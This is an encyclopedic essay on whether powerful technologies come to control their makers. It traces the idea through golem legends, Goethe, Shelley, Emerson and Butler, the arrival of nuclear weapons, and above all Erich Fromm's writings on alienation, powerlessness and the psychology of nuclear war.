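# Whether powerful technologies come to control the people who create them

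## The claim and where it comes from

The idea that people lose control of the powerful things they make, and end up serving them, recurs in folklore, literature, philosophy and social criticism. In its modern form, people build a technology to extend their own power, and eventually the technology, or the system that has grown up around it, determines how they live. Since 1945, defenders of the claim have mostly cited nuclear weapons and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Opponents answer that people always remain in charge of technology, though not always the same people, and that describing machines as in control obscures who is making the decisions.

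### What the claim can mean

The sentence "technology controls its makers" can describe at least four different situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Taken literally, the claim means that a technology does something its maker did not want and cannot stop. Anyone who says this has happened should be able to identify what the technology did.

A maker can also come to depend on a tool that works exactly as he intended. A city that relies on electricity for its food, heating and hospitals still has people who can turn the power off, but they will not do it because too much else would stop working. The longer such a system runs well, the harder it becomes to give up.

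Rivalry limits people's control in a different way. Two governments may each build a weapon that both would rather do without, because each fears being the only one that lacks it. Each fully controls its own arsenal and could dismantle it tomorrow, but neither alone can bring about the outcome it would prefer, in which both disarm.

Or the makers may only feel controlled. They could change course, but nobody tries because they are convinced they cannot. This obstacle would disappear if enough people stopped believing in it.

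The warning that intelligent machines could escape control is based on a literal reading of the claim. The view that technology follows its own course is based mainly on our dependence on it, and the argument from arms races is based on rivalry. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm started from the feeling of being ruled, though he thought that people who feel powerless give away real power. People who believe that humans stay in charge can accept that we depend on machines, compete over them and feel helpless before them, but they deny that any of this means machines rule us.

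### The golem, the broom and the creature

Older stories already contain most of these possibilities, and they differ a good deal on whether the maker could have stopped what he began.

The golem of Jewish tradition is an artificial man whom sages bring to life from earth using holy names. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, traces it to a passage in the Talmud. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Nothing goes wrong in this story, and Scholem finds no practical benefit from a golem in any of the early sources. The mystics of medieval Germany treated making a golem as a rite. They walked around a figure of earth while reciting combinations of letters, and they could end its life by walking the other way and reciting the letters in reverse.

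The golem became dangerous only in later stories. From the fifteenth century, German Jews told stories of golems who worked as servants. In the tales about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm who died in 1583, the servant grows every day until he threatens the household. The Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", is written on the golem's forehead. If his master rubs out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead", the golem falls back into dust. Scholem estimates that storytellers moved this plot to Prague and to Rabbi Judah Loew, its best-known hero, only around the second half of the eighteenth century.

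Jakob Grimm published a harsher version in 1808, one of the earliest in German according to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*. A careless master lets his golem grow so tall that he can no longer reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots and wipes the letter from its forehead as it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him. In all of these tales the master can stop the golem, but Grimm's master waits too long to do it safely.

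The golem legend contains less of an ancient fear of technology than modern retellings suggest. Rubin (2013), in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, argues that in roughly 1,500 years of discussion the golem is hardly ever useful and hardly ever dangerous. The golem that escapes its master and wreaks havoc owes most of its fame to twentieth-century plays and films, which borrowed from the style of *Frankenstein*. Even there, Rubin adds, somebody eventually tames it, so modern readers can take the legend to teach that technology is threatening but still useful and within our control.

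In Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), an apprentice alone in the house uses his master's spell to make an old broom carry water for a bath. The broom fills the tub and every basin, then keeps going because the apprentice has forgotten the word that would turn it back into a broom. He calls it a spiteful brute, but it is only carrying out his order. When he splits it with a hatchet, both halves carry water. The master comes home and ends the flood with a single command. The poem is comforting because the master can still stop the broom and returns to do so.

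Writers on machines have often found Goethe's apprentice more useful than the golem. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), titled his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* But as Rubin points out, the golem barely appears in it beyond the title, and Wiener used the apprentice and other familiar tales instead.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Victor Frankenstein, an ambitious young scientist, gives life to a dead body, recoils from what he has made and runs away. The creature finds no place among human beings and takes revenge on his maker. Unlike a golem, he has a mind and a grievance, which Shelley expressed on her title page by quoting the lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks whether he ever requested his Maker to mould him. No word or letter can undo the creature, and no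 master comes home to stop him. Victor can still refuse his demands. When the creature demands a mate, Victor begins making one and then tears it apart. The creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master," and retaliates by killing Victor's closest friend and his bride.

Whether Victor could have prevented all this depends on the edition. Shelley's editors at Marymount University note that his own hubris is to blame in the 1818 version, while in the 1831 revision he is at the mercy of fate or chance. Shelley hardly had to change the events, because the same plot can describe either a man who neglected his duty or a man swept along by forces beyond his control. Much of the later argument about technology is over which of these stories to tell about the same facts.

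### Emerson's things and Butler's machines

The most quoted line on the subject is "Things are in the saddle, / And ride mankind." The American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote it in his *Ode, Inscribed to William H. Channing*, during the Mexican-American War of 1846–48. Channing was a minister who worked for the abolition of slavery, according to Representative Poetry Online's notes to the poem. Emerson complains that his countrymen praise freedom while they make war on a neighbour and tolerate slaveholders. He writes that the horseman serves the horse and the merchant serves the purse, and he distinguishes a "law for man" from a "law for thing". In his account, the law for thing builds towns and fleets, but it runs wild and dethrones the person who follows it.

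Emerson thinks people rank their purposes in the wrong order. He says it is right to fell the forest, tunnel the mountain and launch the steamer. He doesn't expect much from drastic political change either. If the North broke away from the South, as his friend wished, Boston "would serve things still". His remedy is for people to live for friendship, love and truth, and let the state follow as it can. On this view, people can completely reverse the rule of things, one person at a time, but he does not explain how a change of heart in many separate people would ever stop a war.

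Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, supplied the mechanism that Emerson's image lacks. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, says he got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving. On 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter is a satire, but its reasoning is careful enough to set out step by step.

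Butler argues that machinery has developed far faster than any plant or animal, from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He thinks usefulness to people drives this development, much as natural selection drives that of living things, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best and discard the rest. People could therefore breed a successor without planning to, just by continuing to prefer better machines. Preferring machines that regulate themselves matters most, in his view, because self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity.

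Butler supposes that the machines that succeed humanity will not be cruel. They cannot reproduce or repair themselves without human help, so they will look after people much as people look after horses and dogs. He thinks humanity will probably be better off tame than wild. He already sees this process in the growing number of men who spend their lives tending machines. In his account, the problem is that people become dependent on machines through a long series of improvements, each of which looked sensible to whoever made it.

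Butler declares that every machine should be destroyed at once, and that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The argument is clever, but it confuses two senses of "impossible". People may be unable to destroy their machines, or they may be unwilling to accept the consequences, which include hunger and cold. A man who keeps his plough because he wants to eat is hardly its slave. But if giving something up would now do so much harm that no sane person would choose it, the freedom to do so is worth very little. Butler has identified a real difficulty, which recurs with every technology on which people have come to rely.

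Butler did not settle on one answer. In the preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which reworks the letter, he recalls a second newspaper article that treated machines from a different point of view. That view also appears in the novel, where one philosopher regards machines as extra limbs that people have added to their own bodies, so a machine can no more conquer its owner than his arm can. The people of Erewhon, a remote and rather ridiculous invented country, choose the harsher doctrine and destroy nearly three centuries' worth of inventions.

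### 1945

Until the middle of the twentieth century, all of this could be read as metaphor or satire. On 16 July 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico, and in August it destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more. Unlike the apprentice's blunder, the bomb came from a deliberate, organised and successful effort. A government had spent about two billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people to build it, and the scientists in charge knew what it was for. Yet it could also be used against the people who had made it, and Americans had to reckon with that after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Jewish Museum Berlin lists atomic bombs among the many forms that people have since given the golem.

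A nuclear bomb is only partly like the creations in the old stories. It has no desires and cannot act by itself; people have to build it, keep it ready and give the order to use it. The old stories also leave someone alive to learn the lesson, which a large nuclear war might not. So the question changed from whether a creation might rise up to whether people who could see the danger and controlled every weapon were able to remove that danger.

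A fission bomb, the type the United States used in 1945, splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, and the chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of some 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. The first full test, in 1952, had the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The handful of bombs that existed in 1945 could destroy cities, but hydrogen bombs in large numbers put whole societies at risk.

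Ballistic missiles then took away most of the time commanders had to reconsider. Nobody can call one back after launch, as a commander can with a bomber. A rocket drives the missile upward for a few minutes, then the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. The flight between continents takes about half an hour.

Defence against such an attack is very difficult, so the nuclear powers have relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's first strike, so governments keep missiles on hard-to-find submarines and in hardened underground silos, and bombers that can take off at short notice. They also run early-warning systems, with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. A warning gives leaders a few minutes to decide whether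 to fire their silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. A government makes its retaliation more certain in the hope of being safer from attack, but this leaves it less room to hold back if a warning is false.

Erich Fromm (1900–1980) made nuclear weapons a central example of people ruled by their own creations. He was born in Frankfurt to orthodox Jewish parents, trained as a psychoanalyst in Berlin and settled in New York after the Nazis came to power. His social criticism combined Freud's psychology with Marx's account of society, most famously in *Escape from Freedom* (1941), which asks why people under economic strain give up their independence and submit to a leader. He also campaigned for peace and helped to found the American anti-nuclear group SANE in 1957. Spartacus Educational's *Erich Fromm* relates that he traced his doubts about arms to 1914, when a Latin teacher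 who had always said that Germany's weapons would keep the peace was delighted when war broke out.

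## Fromm on alienation and powerlessness

Fromm thought that machines and weapons rule people only because people hand over their own powers to the things they make, forget having done so, and then obey them. Others had made this argument about religion long before he applied it to industry. In *Beyond the Chains of Illusion*, a book about his debts to Marx and Freud, Fromm (1962) explained where he had found it.

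### Gods, workers and idols

Fromm used the word alienation for the condition in which people are ruled by their own powers and products, which they experience as something foreign. The German philosopher Hegel first developed the concept, describing God as becoming alien to himself and returning to himself in the course of history. Ludwig Feuerbach, a younger German philosopher, reversed this by arguing that God represents human powers that people have transferred to a being outside themselves. In his view, believers can then reach those powers only through worship, and the richer they make God, the poorer they become.

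In manuscripts of 1844, Marx applied the argument about religion to factory work. In his view, a worker puts his life into the thing he makes, and his life then belongs to that thing instead of to him. The more he produces, the less he has left, until his own product faces him as an independent and hostile power. His work also becomes alien to him, because he does it only to stay alive, and he becomes estranged from nature and other people. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that a craftsman uses his tool, while in the factory the machine uses the worker, who has to follow its movements.

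Fromm insisted that Marx kept the idea of alienation all his life. He quoted *The German Ideology*, in which Marx describes how the things people produce together become a power above them that escapes their control and upsets their calculations. Yet Marx did not treat such powers as persons. In another passage that Fromm quoted, Marx wrote that history "does nothing" and that living people do everything, in pursuit of their own ends.

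Fromm's oldest source was the Hebrew prophets' attack on idols. He thought they objected to a man spending his strength and skill on building a figure and then bowing down to it as if he had not made it, more than to the number of gods. In Psalm 135, idols have eyes but cannot see, and the people who make them become like them. For Fromm, idolatry means submitting to something you have made because you have projected your own powers into it.

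In all of Fromm's examples, people put one of their own powers, such as intelligence or courage, into an object, a person or an institution. They then forget that the power was theirs, so they see this idol as an independent force and submit to it. The submission depends on the forgetting, because a carver who remembered carving an idol would hardly ask it for help.

People submit to their idols partly because doing so makes them feel strong. Fromm's model was the patient who falls in love with his psychoanalyst. Freud explained such feelings as left over from childhood, but Fromm thought this was incomplete. In his view, the patient has projected his own love, intelligence and courage onto the analyst. He can feel wise and secure only by submitting to the analyst, and losing the analyst would mean losing himself. But each time he submits, he keeps less of these qualities for himself, which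 makes him weaker and his idol stronger.

This last step follows more easily for gods than for machines. If Feuerbach was right, a god has only the power its believers give it, and would disappear if they stopped believing. A power loom keeps weaving no matter what the weaver thinks of it, and a better loom may well make him richer. Fromm partly conceded the point in a footnote. He wrote that Marx's theory that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism was wrong, and speculated that the analogy with religion had helped to mislead Marx.

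### What the powerless person believes

Fromm had reached much of this a quarter of a century earlier, through his work with patients. *On the Feeling of Powerlessness* (Fromm, 1937) begins with a split in what he called the bourgeois character, the personality typical of middle-class society. People had mastered nature more completely than ever before and could, for the first time, satisfy everyone's material needs, yet they felt like the servants of their own creations. They were just as submissive in politics. Fromm predicted that historians would wonder why the masses had let governments prepare for war, and even supported them, when a child could see where the preparations were leading.

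Fromm wrote about the feeling of powerlessness, the conviction that nothing one does will change an outcome. In its severe form, a person believes that he cannot make anything happen by his own will, that nobody takes him seriously, and that other people do not even see him. One of Fromm's patients, a widely cited scientist, was surprised every time anyone thought what he said was important. Another patient dreamed that a waiter kept the change from her ten-dollar bill and that neither of the two police officers she ran to would help her.

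Such a belief tends to be self-fulfilling. People who are sure they can do nothing to win affection do not try, and when nobody loves them, they conclude that they were born without the necessary qualities.

Fromm thought that the conviction of being powerless was mostly unconscious, because being fully aware of it is almost unbearable. Patients who were aware of it were usually so ill, and functioned so badly, that they no longer had to keep up a pretence. Others explained it away by blaming a weak constitution or an unhappy childhood, or by piling up difficulties until giving up looked reasonable. For example, an official who cannot write a report remembers that his wife is sick, that he owes a friend a letter and that the room is cold.

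People who are less aware of their feeling of powerlessness prefer to hope. They expect a miracle from a new love affair, a new doctor or a fresh sheet of paper, or they trust that their problems will resolve themselves in time. Fromm described a talented author who had supposedly worked for seven years on what he believed would be one of the most important books in world literature, but had not written a line.

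People who have buried the feeling of powerlessness more deeply may look like the opposite of powerless. Some rush about, ordering dozens of books and consulting every expert, but never get to the task. Some tyrannise their wives and children. Fromm thought healthy people have less need to disguise the feeling, because their tasks are mostly routine and nobody expects anything else of them.

Fromm finds underlying powerlessness in both the man who does nothing and the man who never stops. This is perceptive as a description of patients, but it makes the wider theory hard to test, because it is difficult to imagine anyone whose behaviour would count against it. Fromm based his account mainly on neurotic cases and said he could easily find traces of the same feeling in healthy people. He left it to later studies to discover how common the feeling was, so his account of the middle class was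 a conjecture until somebody did those studies.

Fromm nevertheless applied this idea to politics. In the countries that lost the First World War, he saw a burst of activity that produced new constitutions and symbols but changed nothing fundamental. Appeals for patience followed, and finally a faith in gifted leaders that helped the authoritarian state to power. He observed that a German slogan of 1918, "Socialism is on the March", described socialism itself as marching and left out the people.

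Fromm thought some of this helplessness was real, meaning that people could not change an outcome whatever they believed. The average adult could not choose his work freely or influence an economic crisis, and even in a democracy he was far from the centres of power. Society told him that success depended on his own efforts, so he also blamed himself.

Fromm traced the feeling of powerlessness to childhood, when adults fail to take the child seriously. His symbol for this was the toy telephone, which a child dials just as an adult would but reaches nobody. The feeling is therefore partly a distortion and partly an accurate view of the person's situation. Information does little to cure it because, Fromm wrote, someone who expects to change nothing has no real interest in learning how things could change.

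### The golem in *The Sane Society*

In *The Sane Society*, Fromm (1955) extended the diagnosis to whole countries. He argued that a society can be sick, and that its members may fail to notice because they all share what he called a "socially patterned defect." A man who acts like an automaton among millions who do the same feels normal, and may even be proud of what is wrong with him. Fromm therefore judged a society by whether it met what he took to be people's objective needs, including love, creative work and a sense of self, rather than by what they said they wanted.

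The obvious objection to Fromm is that he presented his own moral ideals as medicine. Hausdorff (1972), in *Theories of Transformation*, reports that the psychiatrist Gregory Zilboorg asked how a culture could have paranoia any more than it could have pneumonia. Patrick Mullahy, a former admirer, accused Fromm of replacing clinical data with ethical ideas.

Fromm's data were thin. He pointed out that in 1946 prosperous, peaceful Denmark had about 35 suicides per 100,000 adults, while the Republic of Ireland had fewer than four. He admitted that this proved nothing in itself, and the two countries differed in much besides wealth, including religion. He also asked classes of undergraduates to imagine three days alone in a room with good books but no radio or light reading. About 90 per cent expected something between acute panic and a very trying time. But the students were only imagining the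 experience, and dreading boredom is quite different from being ruled by things.

In the book's chapter on modern capitalism, Fromm writes that people have built a complicated social machine to run their technical one, and that modern man feels himself to be "the servant of a Golem, which his hands have built". The more gigantic the forces he unleashes, the more powerless he feels. Unlike the master in the old tales, who knew he could stop his golem, Fromm's modern man no longer recognises that he is the master.

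By the end of the book, Fromm applies the image of the golem to people instead of the machine. He warns that people may become robots. Since human beings cannot live as robots and stay sane, he says, they will turn into "Golems" and destroy their world because they can no longer stand the boredom. The psalm similarly says that people come to resemble the idols they make.

Fromm examines the occupations of an industrial economy and finds alienation in each. The worker repeats movements that someone else has timed. The manager treats goods and people as numbers. Shareholders legally own the company but have almost no say in how it is run.

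Fromm supported his point about shareholders with evidence from a study by A. A. Berle and G. C. Means of the 200 largest American companies around 1930. Owners with all or most of the shares controlled companies that held only 6 per cent of the group's total wealth. The rest were controlled by the management, by a minority of the shareholders, or by people who used a legal device to keep control with a small holding. Shareholders still had the legal right to elect the management, but most held too few shares to make attending the meetings worthwhile.

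The shareholders have plainly lost control, and would have lost it no matter how confident they felt. But other people have gained that control, so someone who believes that humans always remain in charge could cite the same figures.

Fromm argued that even the people at the top are not in control. He wrote that the state and the economy "run wild", and compared their leaders to a man on a runaway horse who is proud of staying in the saddle although he cannot steer. As evidence, he pointed to recurring depressions and wars, which people treat as natural disasters but cause themselves, without intending to or understanding what they are doing. Similarly, the laws of the market result from what everybody does, but nobody can change them by wishing.

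In *The Present Human Condition*, Fromm argues that people turn their life forces into things and institutions, and then worship them. They put their feeling for one another into the state, so a man who thinks only of himself in private life will die for his fellow citizens in a war. They put their wisdom and courage into their leaders. Emerson had written that things are in the saddle and ride mankind, and Fromm ends the essay by saying that mankind should ride things instead.

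Leaders are probably Fromm's best example. He points out in *The Sane Society* that a leader and a state are what they are by the consent of the governed. Like Feuerbach's god, a dictator has little strength of his own. His power comes from other people's obedience, and if enough of them withdrew it at once, he would have almost none left.

### Two rules and no plan

By 1968 Fromm was using the language of computers. In a June television interview with Edwin Newman of NBC, later published as *Is man alive?* (2012), he adopted the historian Lewis Mumford's word "megamachine" for a society organised as one great machine, and asked what its members were programmed with.

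Fromm named two rules. The first is that whatever is technically possible ought to be done. If people can travel into space or make the most devastating weapons, they should. In older traditions, people asked whether a thing was true or beautiful, or helped people to grow, but under this rule those questions no longer count. The second rule is maximum efficiency. Organisations run more smoothly when the people in them are interchangeable, so efficiency works against individuality. Fromm doubted that following this rule even made work efficient, because bored people put little energy into it.

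Newman asked whether anybody was doing this programming deliberately, and Fromm said no. The rulers of ancient Egypt had a plan and a vision when they organised a whole people to build the pyramids. "Our elite, I think, has no plan and no vision," he said; the programming follows from the logic of the machine. This means he doesn't have to find a conspiracy, but it also brings him close to the language Marx rejected, in which abstractions act instead of people. His theory is easier to defend if one remembers that both rules are beliefs about what people ought to do, and that the engineers, officials and voters who hold them could give them up.

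Zbigniew Brzezinski, then a political scientist at Columbia University, had written about a coming "technotronic society", in which attractive personalities would use the latest means of communication to manipulate the emotions of millions of unorganised citizens. Fromm thought this an excellent description but rejected the conclusion he attributed to Brzezinski, that nothing could change the trend and people should make the best of it. He said the radical left was just as pessimistic, since it held that American society was past saving.

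Newman wondered whether anyone had ever reversed a trend on this scale. Fromm answered that the trend was about fifty years old, not several centuries old, and that changing direction mattered more than how far one went. He gave no example of a society that had reversed such a trend. Instead, he compared the situation to that of a patient with a 15 per cent chance of survival, whose doctors do everything they can despite the odds. The comparison gives a good reason to try, but it does not show whether the trend can be reversed. Fromm admitted that if he went by his thinking alone, the megamachine was perhaps the more likely future.

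Fromm told Newman that nobody wanted to get rid of machines or computers. His remedy, proposed earlier in *The Present Human Condition*, was to keep large-scale production and automation but allow only as much centralisation as industry needed. Everyone who worked in an enterprise would share in managing it. In politics, thousands of face-to-face groups would study the facts, discuss them and vote, and their decisions would feed into a new lower house.

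By 1968 Fromm was suggesting groups of 50 or 100 people and pointing out that computers could count their votes within a day. He did not think the issues were too difficult for them. He believed that someone who read a good newspaper knew about as much about foreign policy as the leading members of the State Department.

Fromm thought that spiritual, political and economic life had to change together. In *The Present Human Condition*, he blamed earlier failures on reformers who changed only one part of life. He argued that a purely spiritual gospel had ended in the Roman Catholic Church, a purely political revolution in Robespierre and Napoleon, and a purely economic socialism in Stalinism. His remedy is therefore thorough but very hard to begin, because people who feel powerless would have to change every part of life at once.

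### Ruled, or feeling ruled?

In *The Sane Society*, Fromm describes powerlessness sometimes as a feeling and sometimes as a fact. He defines alienation as "a mode of experience" and says modern man feels like a golem's servant. A dozen pages later, he writes of "our actual helplessness" before the forces that govern us. If he means only that people feel powerless, a change of mind would be enough to free them.

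Sometimes people are powerless because they feel powerless. Suppose 200,000 people oppose a policy that their government would drop if half of them protested, but each thinks protest is useless and stays at home. Each is right that one more protester would make no difference, but together they could end the policy. It is fair to say that the policy controls them, although it survives because of what they believe. This is the unloved patient's mistake on the scale of a country, and Fromm's theory explains it well. To show that this has really happened, one would need a case in which people's beliefs and the outcome changed but their circumstances did not.

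A depression, by contrast, can happen without anyone worshipping the market or forgetting that human beings run it. A firm that dismisses workers when sales fall may feel fully in control, and so may a family that puts off buying a car. The slump is the sum of such decisions, and although the people who made them have lost control of the result, most would do the same again. Fromm nevertheless counts depressions among the clearest signs of alienation. His best defence is that people do not even want to control economic laws, and that this unwillingness needs explaining. But their unwillingness would explain why the system lasts, not how it produces slumps.

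The sociologist Paul Kecskemeti criticized the theory on different grounds in his Commentary review of *The Sane Society*. He agreed that modern life impoverishes the sense of self, but he thought the feeling of being the creator of one's own acts "can only be an illusion", because even the simplest meaningful act depends on other people and the outside world. Fromm had shown in earlier books that a craving to submit can be neurotic. Kecskemeti replied that the fear of being dominated can be neurotic too, since people who dread domination deny their limits, just as people who crave submission ignore their powers.

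His practical objection was that somebody would still have to coordinate the work if workers took over management. The new controls would be political, and he expected them to restrict individual freedom far more than the existing mixed economy did.

Fromm can answer the charge that he denied human limits, because he objected to submission rather than dependence. In *Beyond the Chains of Illusion*, he took from Marx the view that a person is complete only in relation to other people and to nature. A patient depends on a doctor without making an idol of her if he follows her advice, understands roughly why, and could go to another doctor. By the same distinction, people are ruled by what they have made when they can no longer take back the power they gave it, however they feel about it. Fromm also wrote that people would always face contradictions they could never finally resolve, so Kecskemeti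 was wrong to suppose that he promised a life without conflict.

Fromm is weaker on the political controls. He granted that capitalism favours political freedom and that central planning risks dictatorship, and he meant his small groups to avoid both dangers. But a meeting of 100 people cannot prevent a depression or a war, which were his chief examples of helplessness. For those he wanted international planning, complete disarmament and eventually forms of world government. A citizen who feels lost in a nation of 200 million would have an even smaller share in governing the world, and Fromm did not explain how the face-to-face groups would give him more influence over it than his vote gives him over Washington.

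## Fromm on nuclear weapons

On nuclear weapons, Fromm mainly asked why people who knew the danger did so little to remove it. Between the mid-1950s and 1964 he gave three answers: people had grown cleverer but not wiser, fear had made their political thinking paranoid, and many did not love life enough to defend it.

Fromm does not argue in either of his two essays on the psychology of nuclear war that the bomb rules the people who built it, though the idea would fit his theory of alienation well. In *War Within Man*, Fromm (1963) complained of an "idolatry of things", but the idols he named there were law and order, and consumption. In *The Present Human Condition*, he called modern man helpless before forces of his own making, by which he meant social and economic forces.

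Fromm (1964), in *Creators and Destroyers*, came nearer to the idea when he described *homo mechanicus*, a man who prefers gadgets to living things. He suggested that such a man may be more proud than afraid of devices that can kill millions of people within minutes. But a man can be proud of a weapon without submitting to it. Citing Fromm for the view that the bomb controls its makers means extending his general theory to a case he treated differently. In these essays he worried mostly about the state of mind of the people who owned the bomb.

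### Intelligence without reason

In *The Present Human Condition*, written in the mid-1950s, Fromm blamed the danger on a gap between technical intelligence, which lets people make and manipulate things, and reason, which would tell them how to use those things. He thought intelligence was rising while reason decayed, so people were gaining enormous material power without the wisdom to use it. This describes the problem more than it explains it, since it leaves open why reason was decaying.

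In *Beyond the Chains of Illusion*, Fromm wrote that if humanity perished in a nuclear war, it would be because a "consensus of stupidity" had kept people from seeing reality and acting on it. He thought every society has some thoughts it cannot allow its members to have, and that people keep these thoughts out of their own awareness because they fear ending up alone. He considered the need to belong stronger than sexual desire, and often stronger than the wish to live. He imagined a member of a warrior tribe who is disgusted by killing. The man would become an outcast if he admitted the feeling, so he never notices it and develops a symptom such as vomiting instead. A citizen who thought his country's nuclear strategy insane would likewise risk isolation among people who called it defence.

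Fromm added that when a society or a class has no real hope of improving its position, its members hold on to their fictions, because the truth would only make them feel worse. Eighteenth-century middle-class writers could see through the fictions of feudalism because they had a use for the truth. If he was right, people will face the truth about nuclear war only when they can do something about it, and descriptions of its horrors will achieve little on their own.

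But many people did see the danger. Fromm himself opened *Creators and Destroyers* by saying that people knew nuclear war was possible and how destructive it would be. He could answer with a distinction he drew elsewhere between knowing something intellectually and knowing it with feeling. The psychiatrist Roy Menninger, commenting on *War Within Man*, made the similar point that people talk fluently about megatons but hardly anyone has a realistic idea of one. He suspected that "denial" was too simple a name for this, because people form their attitudes partly from experience and almost nobody had experienced a nuclear explosion. On Menninger's account, people can fail to grasp the danger without repressing anything.

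### Paranoid thinking and disarmament

In 1961 Fromm published *May Man Prevail?*, a book about American foreign policy in which he diagnosed a different fault, paranoid thinking. The writer Stuart Chase gave a friendly account of it in *Doomsday on a Small Planet*, published in the Saturday Review that November. A paranoid person imagines that everyone, even his family, is conspiring against him. Fromm thought that a whole society could fall into this condition, as in the seventeenth-century fear of witches. He also thought that people on each side of the Cold War projected onto the enemy the evil they feared in themselves, and felt virtuous as a result. Chase had noticed something similar that summer in Russia, where people talked about "Wall Street" just as many Americans talked about "The Kremlin".

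Fromm saw the Soviet Union as a conservative society run by managers, and he thought its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, neither needed nor wanted war. If so, much of the arms race rested on a misunderstanding, and the American and Soviet governments could reach an agreement once they saw each other accurately. Fromm wanted psychological disarmament to accompany physical disarmament, or even to come first.

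Fromm rejected deterrence as a permanent policy. According to Chase, he argued that "arms control" that leaves each side able to retaliate is a form of armament, and may even require more weapons. As more countries acquired the bomb, led by China, the United States would have to watch a dozen nations instead of one, and the danger of an accident would steadily increase. Fromm therefore called for universal, complete and controlled disarmament.

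Fromm had a more modest proposal for Germany, where he thought both sides had reason to be afraid. The West could reduce the threat that an armed West Germany posed to the Russians, who had lost twenty million people in the Second World War, in exchange for a guarantee that West Berlin would remain free. This was a traditional bargain between rivals, which they could make without first overcoming their paranoia.

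Fromm also attacked the strategist Herman Kahn, who had claimed that the United States could recover from a nuclear attack that killed a third or more of its people. Fromm replied that Kahn had ignored the mass psychosis that would probably follow, which Fromm expected to be worse than the one in Europe during the Black Death. He was just as troubled by how blandly people could accept sixty million deaths, which he took as a sign of growing indifference to life.

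In a passage Chase quotes, the book describes the poised missile, and the computer connected to it, as the most pervasive reality in anyone's life. This suggests that people could live under the weapon's power even if nobody ever fired it. That may have been true of the missile crews, but applying it to everyone else is hard to reconcile with Fromm's complaint that most people went on as if the danger did not exist.

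A much less friendly reviewer in Time magazine complained that readers were taking Fromm seriously as an expert on military strategy because he was a famous psychoanalyst, and accused him of blaming the Cold War mainly on the paranoia of the American middle class. Chase, by contrast, reports that Fromm found the illness in both East and West. Most damagingly, the reviewer said Fromm had assured his readers that Khrushchev wanted to end the Cold War so badly that he would never think of using Cuba as a military base. Little more than a year later, Khrushchev put nuclear missiles there.

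This mistake weakens Fromm's case more than an ordinary bad prediction would, because calling a fear paranoid requires knowing that it exceeds the real danger. On Cuba, the suspicious people were right and Fromm was wrong, despite his confidence. They may still have been wrong about much else, and a person can be paranoid about an enemy who really is dangerous. But the diagnosis depends on what Khrushchev intended, and psychoanalytic training gave Fromm no special knowledge of that.

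### Love of life and love of death

Fromm worked out his third explanation in *War Within Man*, which the peace section of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, published before his book *The Heart of Man* appeared. He took its central term, "necrophilous", from the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno. In 1936, at the University of Salamanca, a follower of General Millán Astray shouted the general's motto, "Long live death!" Unamuno, the university's rector, called it a necrophilous and senseless cry.

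Fromm used the word necrophilia, which usually refers to a sexual perversion, for a type of character. The necrophilous person is attracted to dead, decaying and mechanical things. He loves force, because all force ultimately rests on the power to kill. He also craves order and certainty, which living things never give him. Biophilia is the opposite, the love of life. The biophilous person would rather build than hold on to what he has, prefers finding something new to the security of confirming the old, and tries to influence others by love, reason and example.

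Fromm's clearest example of the necrophilous type was Hitler. Adolf Eichmann, who transported Jews as he would have transported coal, showed the type's orderly side. In *Creators and Destroyers*, Fromm gave a far more ordinary example, a mother who is always interested in her child's illnesses and failures but does not respond to his joy. He thought that only the insane are purely necrophilous and only saints purely biophilous. Everyone else is a mixture, and what matters is which tendency is stronger.

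Freud had set a death instinct against a life instinct, but he thought both were inborn and fairly constant, so circumstances could only turn a person's destructiveness outward or inward. Fromm thought the love of death grows when the love of life fails to develop. He admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation for this failure, but tentatively suggested that children pick up the love of life from people who have it, and that they need affection, stimulation and freedom from threats. Adults, in his view, need security, justice and the chance to act on their own initiative.

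Fromm thought that a person who fails to rise above his circumstances by creating something may try to do so by destroying something. He can forget how powerless he feels by imposing his will on another living creature. On this account, weapons would appeal most to people who are convinced they don't matter.

Fromm then applied the theory to nuclear war. People could at least hope for defence, profit or glory from earlier wars, but he saw none of these in a war that would burn half of a country's population within hours. He asked why people with children and grandchildren did not protest. He granted that there were many answers, but thought none was satisfactory unless it included the possibility that people do not love life, or even that death attracts many of them.

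Fromm believed that industrial society encourages this condition. Large organisations administer people as if they were things, and people come to care more for gadgets than for one another. They have plenty of excitement, which they mistake for joy in living. He blamed communist and capitalist societies alike, but did not think industry had to have this effect. He asked how a "humanist industrialism" might be possible, and admitted that nobody had found the answer.

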